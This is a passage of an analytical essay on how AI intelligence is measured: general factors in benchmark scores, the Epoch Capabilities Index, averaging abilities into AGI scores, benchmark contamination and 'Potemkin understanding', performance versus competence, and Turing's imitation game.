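Model size could help explain the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Ilić and Gignac also cite a 2023 experiment in which Google built its PaLM 2 model in four sizes and tested them on 27 benchmarks. The larger versions generally did better, so size affects performance and isn't merely correlated with it.

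Kearns argues that the general factor may be little more than a proxy for model size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he subtracted the score predicted by each model's size. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns then used his own statistical model, in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. This produced two large factors instead, which accounted for 41 and 36 per cent.

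That seems to support his argument, but his model also differs from the ordinary one by stretching the scores near the top and bottom of each test. On a two-choice test, where guessing gives 50 per cent, an improvement from 95 to 99 per cent counts about five times as much as one from 70 to 74. Kearns also ran a version that stretches the scores but ignores size, and its two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 per cent. The stretching, rather than size, therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. Whether these models have one large factor or two depends partly on which gains in score count as equal. The same question makes it doubtful that IQ is an interval scale. Kearns's method also allows factors to correlate, so a general factor could still lie above the two.

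It isn't obvious that researchers should remove the effect of model size. If more parameters make a model better at everything, size is one of the causes of the general factor. Similarly, subtracting the effect of muscle mass from people's scores in lifting, pushing and throwing would weaken the correlations among the three, but it wouldn't show that strength isn't real.

Krakauer also considers the explanations that models learn from much the same text and that they share one mechanism. Nearly all use a design called the transformer, and nearly all learn by predicting text. But a feature that every model has can't explain why some score higher than others. If the text is responsible, some models must have learned from more of it, learned from better text, or absorbed it better. If a mechanism is responsible, it must work better in some models.

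The explanation from training text resembles Thomson's account of human *g*, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small elements. Training text contains many facts and methods, and each benchmark requires some of them. A model that has learned more of them will do better on nearly every benchmark, even if it has no general ability. The explanation from a mechanism would apply if, for example, some models were better at keeping track of the steps in an argument on any subject.

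The general factor may partly measure a developer's resources, just as a school's results in every subject may partly reflect its budget. A company with more chips and better engineers can improve its models' data, size and training at once. Developers also know which benchmarks people will look at and can work on all of them.

Experiments could distinguish between these explanations, and they are much easier to do on models than on people. A developer could train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes mathematics, and test both on law and reading. If the model without mathematics did worse at those too, learning mathematics must improve something that other tasks also use. If it did worse only at mathematics, that would favour the explanation from many separate elements.

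### Achievement and intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai suspect that AI systems show achievement, meaning expertise in content they have trained on, more than intelligence. Ilić and Gignac didn't think their results could decide between the two, so they called what they found "artificial general ability", which could be either. Krakauer reports the name as "Artificial General Achievement" and says they concluded it was achievement, but they left the question open. Finding a general factor doesn't settle it, because scores on achievement tests also correlate with each other. Spearman's own evidence for a general factor consisted largely of examination results.

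Settling the matter requires knowing how a system came to do well. Ilić and Gignac describe a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's computer Watson had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests. At the first level, the programmers could supply data and procedures after seeing the tests, much as IBM had prepared Watson for the quiz. At the second, the computer would have to rely on what it already had, and only success at this level would count as intelligence.

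Ilić and Gignac suggest that LLMs partly meet the second condition because developers are not supposed to train on benchmarks. But developers can train on very similar questions without breaking that rule. The word "achievement" may also be too broad. A model that applies algebra from textbooks to a problem unlike any it has seen relies on its training, as a person would.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

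If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a single score should describe them fairly well. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines results from many benchmarks by assuming that each model has one level of capability, C, and each benchmark has one level of difficulty, D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

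1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose a is 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 150, about 88 per cent at difficulty 130 and about 12 per cent at difficulty 170. A statistical procedure finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published results together. This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they did take.

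Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give these values for some of the leading models of their time.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index is at best an interval scale, so Astra is not 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5. Adding 1,000 to every C and every D would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving a. A model's index score also depends on which other results are in the data. A later edition gives o1 a score of 142.7, although the model had not changed.

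More importantly, the procedure assumes a single dimension without testing for it. A model that is superb at mathematics and poor at everything else may therefore get the same score as an all-rounder. This matters less while most models have similar strengths and weaknesses, as the factor analyses suggest they do.

To place a person on the index, researchers would have to give them the same benchmarks as the models, under comparable conditions. Published human scores are not enough, because they often come from specialists in each subject. Combining a physicist's score in physics with a programmer's score in programming would not measure any one person's ability.

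The person's scores would also have to fit the formula. Suppose they score 12 per cent on a specialist knowledge test of difficulty 130, and 88 per cent on unfamiliar visual puzzles of difficulty 170. With a at 0.1, the first result implies a capability of 110 and the second a capability of 190. At the midpoint, 150, the formula predicts 88 per cent on the knowledge test and 12 per cent on the puzzles, the reverse of the person's scores. Such a profile is quite realistic. In March 2026 people could solve the games in ARC-AGI-3, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored half a per cent, but few could have matched that model's knowledge of science or law. The difficulties are estimated from models' scores, so a single capability score will only describe a person if the tasks that are hard for models are also hard for people.

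### Giving human tests to models

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) argues that tests designed for people don't work for AI models because they assume a human kind of mind. Reddy tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 with questions based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and converted the results into IQs, which ranged from 85 to 121. Each answer received two marks, one for matching the expected answer exactly and one for being right, as judged by an LLM. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175, and Reddy concludes that comparing human and machine intelligence is meaningless.

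The experiment mostly shows that the marking went wrong. In Reddy's example, a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" gets no credit for an exact match, because the expected answer is just "Paris". Better marking would fix that. Every model also got 100 per cent for exact matches on the knowledge questions, although the judge accepted only 25 to 62 per cent of the same answers. Long answers should have lowered the exact-match score, so a scoring error seems much more likely than a paradox. The IQs look unreliable too. The judge rated GPT-5 above Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four areas, yet GPT-5 has an IQ of 100 and Flash has one of 121. A second method gives Flash an IQ of 81.

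Reddy also states as a theorem that the general factor in LLMs depends on training data, architecture, prompt wording and how a model divides up text, and that it has nothing in common with human *g*. Reddy lists the four influences but does not prove the theorem, and the claim about human *g* may or may not be true.

Reddy's remarks on memory contain a better argument. Asking people to repeat a list of digits is a useful test because they can hold only about seven items in mind, and those who can hold more tend to do better on other tests. An LLM still has the whole list in its input when it answers, so it can repeat hundreds of digits, but this doesn't indicate how well it would do at anything else. A test can therefore lose its validity when the test-taker lacks the limitation that made the test informative.

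Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar in a more careful experiment. They adapted three psychological tests designed for people and gave them to ten models and small comparison groups of people. In one test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes and moves to a new box each time the player finds it. The player has to avoid boxes that can't contain it. People found it hard to remember where they had looked, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes only as pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when it also got the same information as text. A low score on this test could therefore mean poor memory in a person but trouble with pictures in a model.

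The researchers also checked whether models and people did relatively well and badly under the same conditions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as closely as people matched one another. The other eight models did not resemble people in this way, and some did relatively better where people did worse. With only 11 people and ten models, this result is preliminary, but it suggests that human tests may suit some models much better than others, which a blanket rejection like Reddy's can't explain.

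A different difficulty, according to Krakauer, is that people and current models both normally work with tools. He compares testing a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write anything down. But if the tester allows tools, the score reflects the tools as well as the person or model.

### Whether it is the same property as human *g*

A general factor can appear in things that nobody considers intelligent. Suppose someone times a hundred desktop computers on sorting a list, compressing a video and recalculating a large spreadsheet. Computers with faster processors would tend to do better at all three, so the results would show a strong general factor. This factor would be useful for choosing a computer, but its only connection with human *g* would be the method of calculation.

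LLMs resemble people more than desktop computers do, since they can take many of the same tests, and some of the results are similar. In Ilić and Gignac's study of LLMs, a set of algebra and statistics questions was most closely related to the general factor, and arithmetic is among the best indicators of *g* in several studies of people.

Other results, however, suggest that the general factor in models differs from the one in people. In people, tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems are often among those most closely related to *g*. One example is Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on Raven's matrices in picture form had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, so the test may be a very poor measure of the general factor in models. But the correlation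 could be low because many models are bad at reading pictures, and the sample was again very small.

The causes probably differ too. People differ in genes, health and schooling, while models differ in parameters, training text and the money spent on them. That alone wouldn't settle the question, because different causes can affect the same property. A person can be tall because of their genes or because they ate well as a child.

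A proper test would give the same varied set of new tasks to many people and many models, and check for measurement invariance between the two groups. None of these studies did this. They compare the strength of the factor in models with published figures for people, but two equally strong factors can consist of quite different things. If performance on Raven's matrices depended strongly on the factor in people and hardly at all in models, scores on the two factors could not be treated as measuring the same thing.

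## Combining many abilities into one score

People and AI models may each have a general factor, but nobody has shown that the two factors measure the same property. Anyone who wants to compare a person and a model with a single number therefore has to combine each one's scores on several abilities, and the result depends on how they combine them.

### When a ranking needs no weights

One profile ranks above another without any weights if it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one, which economists call dominance. For example, someone who scores 80, 70 and 60 on three tests ranks above someone who scores 75, 70 and 40, whichever test matters most.

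| Profile | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 100 | 95 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 95 | 20 | 71.7 | 57.5 |

C dominates B, but neither can be ranked against A by dominance. The arithmetic mean, which adds the three scores and divides by three, puts B ahead of A. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, puts A ahead because one of B's scores is zero, which makes the product zero.

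Dominance becomes rarer as the number of abilities grows. If two profiles are unrelated and each is equally likely to lead on any ability, one dominates the other a quarter of the time with three abilities, but only one time in 512 with ten. Positive correlations make dominance more common, so it is often easy to say which of two AI models is better. A person, a crow and an LLM are much harder to rank because each is far ahead of the others at something.

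### What each average assumes

An average is compensatory if a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, and the geometric mean is much less so. The better choice depends on how tasks use the abilities.

Suppose each task needs only one of the three abilities, all three come up equally often, and a score of 60 means a 60 per cent chance of success. Then A succeeds at 60 per cent of tasks and B at 65 per cent, which match their arithmetic means. But if every task has three parts, one for each ability, the chances multiply. A then succeeds 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 per cent of the time, C 19 per cent and B never, the same order as their geometric means. Real tasks are a mixture of both kinds.

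The geometric mean also requires a true zero. If very easy questions had added 10 points to every score, A's geometric mean would be 70.0 and C's 70.2, which reverses their order. The arithmetic mean avoids this problem but requires a point on one test to be worth as much as a point on another.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to combine an AI system's abilities into one score, uses the arithmetic mean. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and scores each out of 10, so a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

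| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57 or 58** |

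The paper's summary lists GPT-5's total as 58, including 5 points for working memory, but the detailed working memory results add up to only 4, which would make the total 57.

Neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories, such as remembering the next day what a user had told it. GPT-4 also got zero for seeing and hearing, because the version assessed could not process images or sound. GPT-5 had further zeros that the table does not show, including 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up facts and 0 out of 2 for visual reasoning.

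GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability and higher on some, so the weights affect only the size of its lead. The ten abilities have equal weights, but the skills within them do not. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse is worth 1 point, the same as planning, while calculus is worth 2.

A system can earn at most 10 points for each ability, however far it surpasses people. Excellent mathematics can therefore only partly make up for a poor memory, and no system can reach 100 without full marks on everything. Using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one wouldn't change which systems count as AGI, only how close the others appear to be. The cap also prevents any system from ranking above the imagined adult. An actual graduate would probably score below 100, since full marks require mastering all ten abilities.

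Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. For example, a system that scored 90 per cent overall but could not store long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

These scores are now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5's total as 57 on the project's website, which in August 2026 still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A web search found no score for any model released in 2026. Newer models would probably get higher marks for some of the abilities on which these two scored low. GPT-5 got zero for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that Astra would do much better.

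### Fourati's stricter averages

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean can make a system look general even when it lacks an essential ability entirely. Hendrycks and colleagues' own analogy supports him. They compare intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which is limited by the engine's weakest parts. Taken literally, this analogy would make the overall score equal to the lowest of the ten ability scores, so both models would get zero.

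Fourati uses a family of averages that includes the arithmetic and geometric means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. When p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which lets strengths compensate even less. As p decreases without limit, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati's combined measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

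| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway (p = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Combined measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean should strictly be 0. Fourati gets 16 because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the mean above 0. The published figure is consistent with a replacement of one millionth of full marks. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 and its combined score about 36. No test that awards whole points can distinguish a millionth of an ability from a hundredth, so much of the difference between 16 and 39 comes from the choice of replacement, not from GPT-5's abilities.

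The score also depends on the range of p. Averaging over p from 0 to 1, instead of from −1 to 1, would give GPT-5 about 46 per cent. Fourati chose his range to make the score strict without letting the weakest ability determine it entirely. That aim is sensible, but other ranges would also meet it.

Strict averages can also give odd results for people. Suppose a blind person scores 0 for visual processing and 100 for the other nine abilities. Their arithmetic mean is 90, but their geometric mean by Fourati's method is about 25. Few people would accept that blindness removes three quarters of someone's general intelligence. One could leave vision off the list, but the choice of abilities then matters even more than with an arithmetic mean, because a very low score on any one of them can greatly reduce the total. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within auditory processing, GPT-5's score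 for that ability falls from 60 per cent to nearly zero, because the model got no marks for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to the 24 per cent his measure gives it than to 58 per cent. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect the percentage of puzzles a system solves to match the percentage of an educated adult's abilities it has. GPT-6 Astra's 95 per cent on the same puzzles would not show that it has 95 per cent of an adult's abilities.

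Fourati's basic objection is still a good one, but abilities can partly stand in for one another. A developer can make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by including a long record of its work in the input, much as a person with amnesia might use a notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as an expensive workaround that fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated information. If so, the right degree of compensation depends on the length of the task, and no single value of p suits every task. Fourati himself says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

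### Profiles measured against people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes reporting a profile across ten faculties with no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

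In this method, testers give the system a range of private tasks for each of ten faculties. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they report the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten should do well in many practical settings.

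Burnell and colleagues say that a system above all ten medians can match at least half of the people in the sample, but this is true only for each faculty separately, not for all ten together. Suppose people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. Only about one person in eleven is then below the median on all ten, so a system exactly at every median would match or beat only about 9 per cent of people on all ten. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match or beat at least 90 per cent of the sample on all ten.

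Leaving out the total avoids having to weight the ten faculties, but testers still have to combine the tasks within each one. Burnell and colleagues don't specify how, so testers might average the results or fit a statistical model. Averaging the percentiles across faculties is also risky for readers. For example, one system might score half a standard deviation above the human average on two faculties, while another scores three standard deviations above it on one and one below it on the other. The second system has the higher average in standard deviations (1.0 to 0.5), but the first has the higher average percentile (69 to 58), because percentiles compress differences at the extremes.

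So far this is only a plan. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the company's announcement, launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

The framework also measures machines only against people. Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distance with lasers, and that the list of faculties will need to change to include them. A bat's echolocation would raise the same difficulty. Comparing species would require deciding which abilities to add, and a longer list would make dominance even rarer.

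### One claim and several verdicts

People can also disagree about which measure should decide whether a system is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper from June 2026, examines the claim that generative AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. It assesses the claim under five kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

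| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing human workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale of performance and breadth | No, only "Emerging" AGI |
| Matching an adult across a full set of abilities | No, because of gaps such as memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No, because of low scores on ARC-AGI-2 |

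A sixth position rejects the question, on the ground that AGI has no single meaning that could settle it.

The first and fourth definitions can give different results even when both use a well-educated adult as the standard. One counts the tasks on which the system beats the adult, so success in one area can outweigh failure in another. The other requires the system to match the adult in every area. The arithmetic and geometric means also differ in how much a high score can make up for a low one.

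The verdicts are one author's judgements, and no independent raters have checked them. Some may also be outdated. The last relies on a competition entry that solved 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, while leading models solved more than 90 per cent in 2026. But new results alone can't resolve the disagreement, because a system can keep improving at most tasks and still lack one ability that a stricter definition requires.

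The choice of definition can also have financial consequences. According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. The June 2026 paper therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from the result and who may revise it. An author with an interest in the result could choose the tasks or weights after seeing how the system performs, although that interest alone doesn't make the definition wrong.

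### Whether intelligence is a quantity at all

Some critics think the search for better weights starts from a mistake. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus argues that nobody has shown intelligence to be a quantity. It draws on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell, who distinguished quantities such as length from attributes such as nationality. Lengths can be ordered and added. A three-metre plank is as long as a one-metre plank and a two-metre plank laid end to end. Michell argued that psychologists had assigned numbers to mental attributes without first finding out whether those attributes have this additive structure.

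Ranking things does not show that the steps between them are equal. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. The essay makes the same objection to a claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that formula, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence, which is meaningful only if intelligence has equal units.

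This shows that the claim is unproven, but intelligence could still be a quantity. Temperatures don't add up in any obvious way either, since mixing two buckets of water at 20 °C does not produce water at 40 °C. Physicists established indirectly that temperature is a quantity, from its regular relations with heat, pressure and volume. Psychologists might one day do something similar for intelligence.

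Profiles can provide some evidence in the meantime. If one quantity alone determined performance on every test, anyone who was ahead on one test would be ahead on all of them, apart from measurement error. Every pair of profiles could then be ranked without weights. A and B in the first table don't fit this pattern, and neither do people and LLMs, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index example, where a person is weak on specialist knowledge and strong on visual puzzles. Intelligence could still be one of several quantities that affect scores, just as strength is one of several that affect rowing and climbing, but a simple average of the scores would not isolate it.

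A score can be useful even if it doesn't measure a quantity. Doctors rate newborn babies from 0 to 2 on heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and add the five ratings to get an Apgar score. Staff use the total to see quickly which babies may need help, even though it doesn't measure any single property of a baby. Likewise, whatever IQ measures, it predicts how people will do at school and work.

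A single index makes it easier to track AI models' progress as individual benchmarks become too easy. Epoch AI's index puts Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 153.1 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5. Their uncertainty ranges do not overlap, so the later model is clearly ahead. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, and its range overlaps almost completely with Fable 5's, so the index can't show which of the two is ahead. The index is a reasonable way to track similar models, but that is no reason to expect the same number to describe a person or a crow.

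### What could justify a choice of weights

Even with equal weights, a combined score depends on how someone divides the mind into abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval separately, so memory gets 30 per cent of the total. Memory is one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, so equal weights on their list would give it 10 per cent. Speed would drop from 10 per cent to nothing, because Burnell and colleagues measure it separately, arguing that it partly depends on hardware and networks.

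The weights can also come from a factor analysis, with more weight given to the tests most closely related to *g*. But *g* reflects only what varies within the group tested, so an ability that every person has to the same degree would get no weight, even if a crow or an LLM lacked it.

Weights based on economic value have a clearer meaning, but they change with the market. Notes from the Circus points out that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates. These weights would also give a crow a score near zero, since hardly anyone would pay for what it does.

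A stated purpose is probably the best justification for a particular way of combining abilities. Someone choosing an assistant for a hospital could find out which abilities predict good work there and weight them accordingly. The same evidence could show how far the abilities compensate for one another, for example whether excellent medical knowledge ever makes up for a poor memory of the patient. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have yet to show how much each faculty matters in practice. Researchers would also have to check that weights derived from people work for AI systems, since a model may do the same job using a different combination of abilities.

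Even without agreed weights, a researcher can report how much the ranking depends on them. With the arithmetic mean, B stays ahead of A as long as the third ability gets less than about 38 per cent of the weight and the other two share the rest equally. Two people who give it 20 and 35 per cent can therefore agree that B ranks above A. But when one system is best at smelling, another at conversation and a third at recalling facts, each comes first under some set of weights. A hospital might use its own weights to decide which one to employ, without establishing which is the most intelligent.

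## From benchmark scores to understanding

Whatever weights someone chooses for a combined score, the numbers that go into it are test scores, and people usually want these to show more than success on a test. When an LLM does well on a medical exam, for example, many people conclude that it understands medicine. That conclusion takes three steps:

1. The score shows that the model answered these questions correctly.
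2. Answering them correctly shows that it has an ability, such as diagnosing illnesses.
3. Having the ability shows that it understands the subject.

The last step depends on what "understands" means. In one sense, which I'll call practical understanding, a system understands a concept if it can use the concept correctly in new cases. Someone with a practical understanding of prime numbers can work out that 91 isn't one, even if nobody has told them. The other sense is grasp of meaning, which is whatever knowing a word's meaning involves beyond being able to use the word. People who use "understands" this way think two systems could always behave identically even though only one grasped what it was saying. Tests can measure practical understanding, at least in principle, but they can't measure grasp of meaning if it makes no difference to behaviour.

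### Faulty marking and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, has had trouble with the first two steps. The model gets a program and a description of what is wrong with it, and automatic tests check whether the model's changes work. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a failing mark on those problems doesn't show that the model's answer was wrong. They number about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved all 500 problems could in the worst case score only 84 per cent.

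Marking is also difficult when a question has many good answers. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) gives the example of a proof that the derivative of sine is cosine, which can take several equivalent forms. People are too slow to mark thousands of such answers, so testers often use another LLM, which makes mistakes of its own.

OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This doesn't affect the first step, since a memorised solution is still correct, but it undermines the second. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has some ability. Models with the ability pass the test 90 per cent of the time, and models without it pass 10 per cent of the time. A pass then raises that chance to 90 per cent. But if models without the ability have memorised the answers and also pass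 90 per cent of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

This can happen without cheating, because companies train their models on as much of the internet as they can collect, including published benchmarks. Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks, but as the same commenter points out, outsiders then can't check whether the questions are any good.

### Changing a familiar problem

Researchers can detect memorised answers by changing a question so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add numbers in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so that 27 + 62 = 100. The model was nearly perfect at ordinary addition but did much worse in base 9. Most people would also be slower and make mistakes, but someone who understands carrying can work out the answer with a pencil. The Apple experiment with the undersized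 kiwis used the same method.

A tester can also remove information that the answer should depend on. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, cites a 2025 study of medical questions. Models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, but became unreliable after minor changes to the questions. A model that can diagnose a patient without the scan isn't reading the scan, so its score measures a different ability from the one the testers intended.

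In a 2025 study, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94 per cent of the time, but they made far more mistakes when they had to recognise examples, produce new ones or edit existing ones. The researchers call this "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

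Exams work for people because someone who has one ability usually has related ones. A student who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme can almost always recognise a rhyme, so the examiner doesn't need to check. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the same exam is a valid test of an LLM only if LLMs misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. People also misapply definitions they know, as physics teachers often find, so LLMs differ from people partly in degree. But few people would explain a rhyme scheme correctly, break it and then see at once that they had broken it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to have this kind of unfamiliar profile, superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others.

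The error rates in these studies come from models that developers have since replaced, so they shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it implausible that the best models can only repeat familiar answers, but Claude Opus 5's results on Ning's puzzle games showed that performance is still uneven. In February 2026 a commenter at Leiter Reports described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked LLMs of the time to draw a possum and label its parts. They drew the possum well, but the labels often pointed to the wrong places. For example, the label "ear" pointed to a foot. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, thought this was probably an engineering problem that developers would solve within one to three years. These cases don't establish how often the newest models can define a concept but not apply it.

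Some critics think LLMs will always have trouble with new cases because they can only interpolate (fill in gaps between training examples) and never extrapolate beyond them. One commenter at Leiter Reports says that an LLM might write a Beatles song in the style of Webern, but never an original proof or "Eleanor Rigby". Another replies that this distinction fails when problems can vary in many ways. If a new problem has 500 independent features, each with a 99 per cent chance of falling within the range of the training examples, the chance that all 500 do is less than 1 per cent. By this standard, almost everything an LLM does with new input is extrapolation.

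The prediction about original proofs has also fared badly, since AI systems have now solved open mathematical problems. Marcus and his co-authors reply that such proofs mostly come from quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems were open only because few people had tried them. That is a good reason not to treat every solved problem as a great discovery, but human mathematicians also recombine known techniques, and doing so successfully on a new problem is practical understanding as defined here.

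### Performance and competence

A system's performance is what it does on a particular occasion, and its competence is what it is able to do. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction in the 1960s to explain why people who know a language still make mistakes in it. For example, a tired speaker can lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten the grammar.

Performance can exceed competence. The horse Clever Hans got the right answers by reading people's faces, and a model can get them by memorising a benchmark. A tester can detect either problem by removing the help, which for a benchmark means writing new questions.

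Performance can also fall short of competence. Gibbons once seemed bad at pulling in food on a string, a task that other apes manage easily. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck noticed that the strings lay on a flat surface. Gibbons have long, hooked hands that are good for swinging from branches but bad for picking things up. When he raised the strings, the gibbons got the food, so their earlier failures were very little evidence about whether they understood the strings.

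Something similar happened when researchers compared people and LLMs on sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received no explanation of the task. Andrew Lampinen showed that a large model did better than the people had when its prompt included a few examples.

People can apply the distinction selectively, by calling every success of an animal or a machine a trick and every human failure a slip, or the reverse. They can avoid this by naming the interfering factor and testing whether it matters. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, and the gibbons succeeded when they could grip the string. Likewise, someone who says an LLM failed only because a question was badly worded should be able to get a better result by rewording it without giving away the answer.

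### Turing's imitation game

Even if a model really has an ability, the third step remains. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, tried to avoid arguments about what thinking is. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. "Can machines think?" is too unclear to answer, and settling it by how people use the words would reduce it to an opinion poll.
2. Written questions can test almost any intellectual skill without penalising a machine for its appearance or voice.
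3. So it is better to ask whether a machine could do well in a game of written conversation.

In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the simpler version that most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

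Turing's imitation game tests practical understanding. It can't detect whether a machine grasps meaning, apart from how it behaves. Turing thought it unreasonable to demand proof of this from machines, since people assume it of one another.

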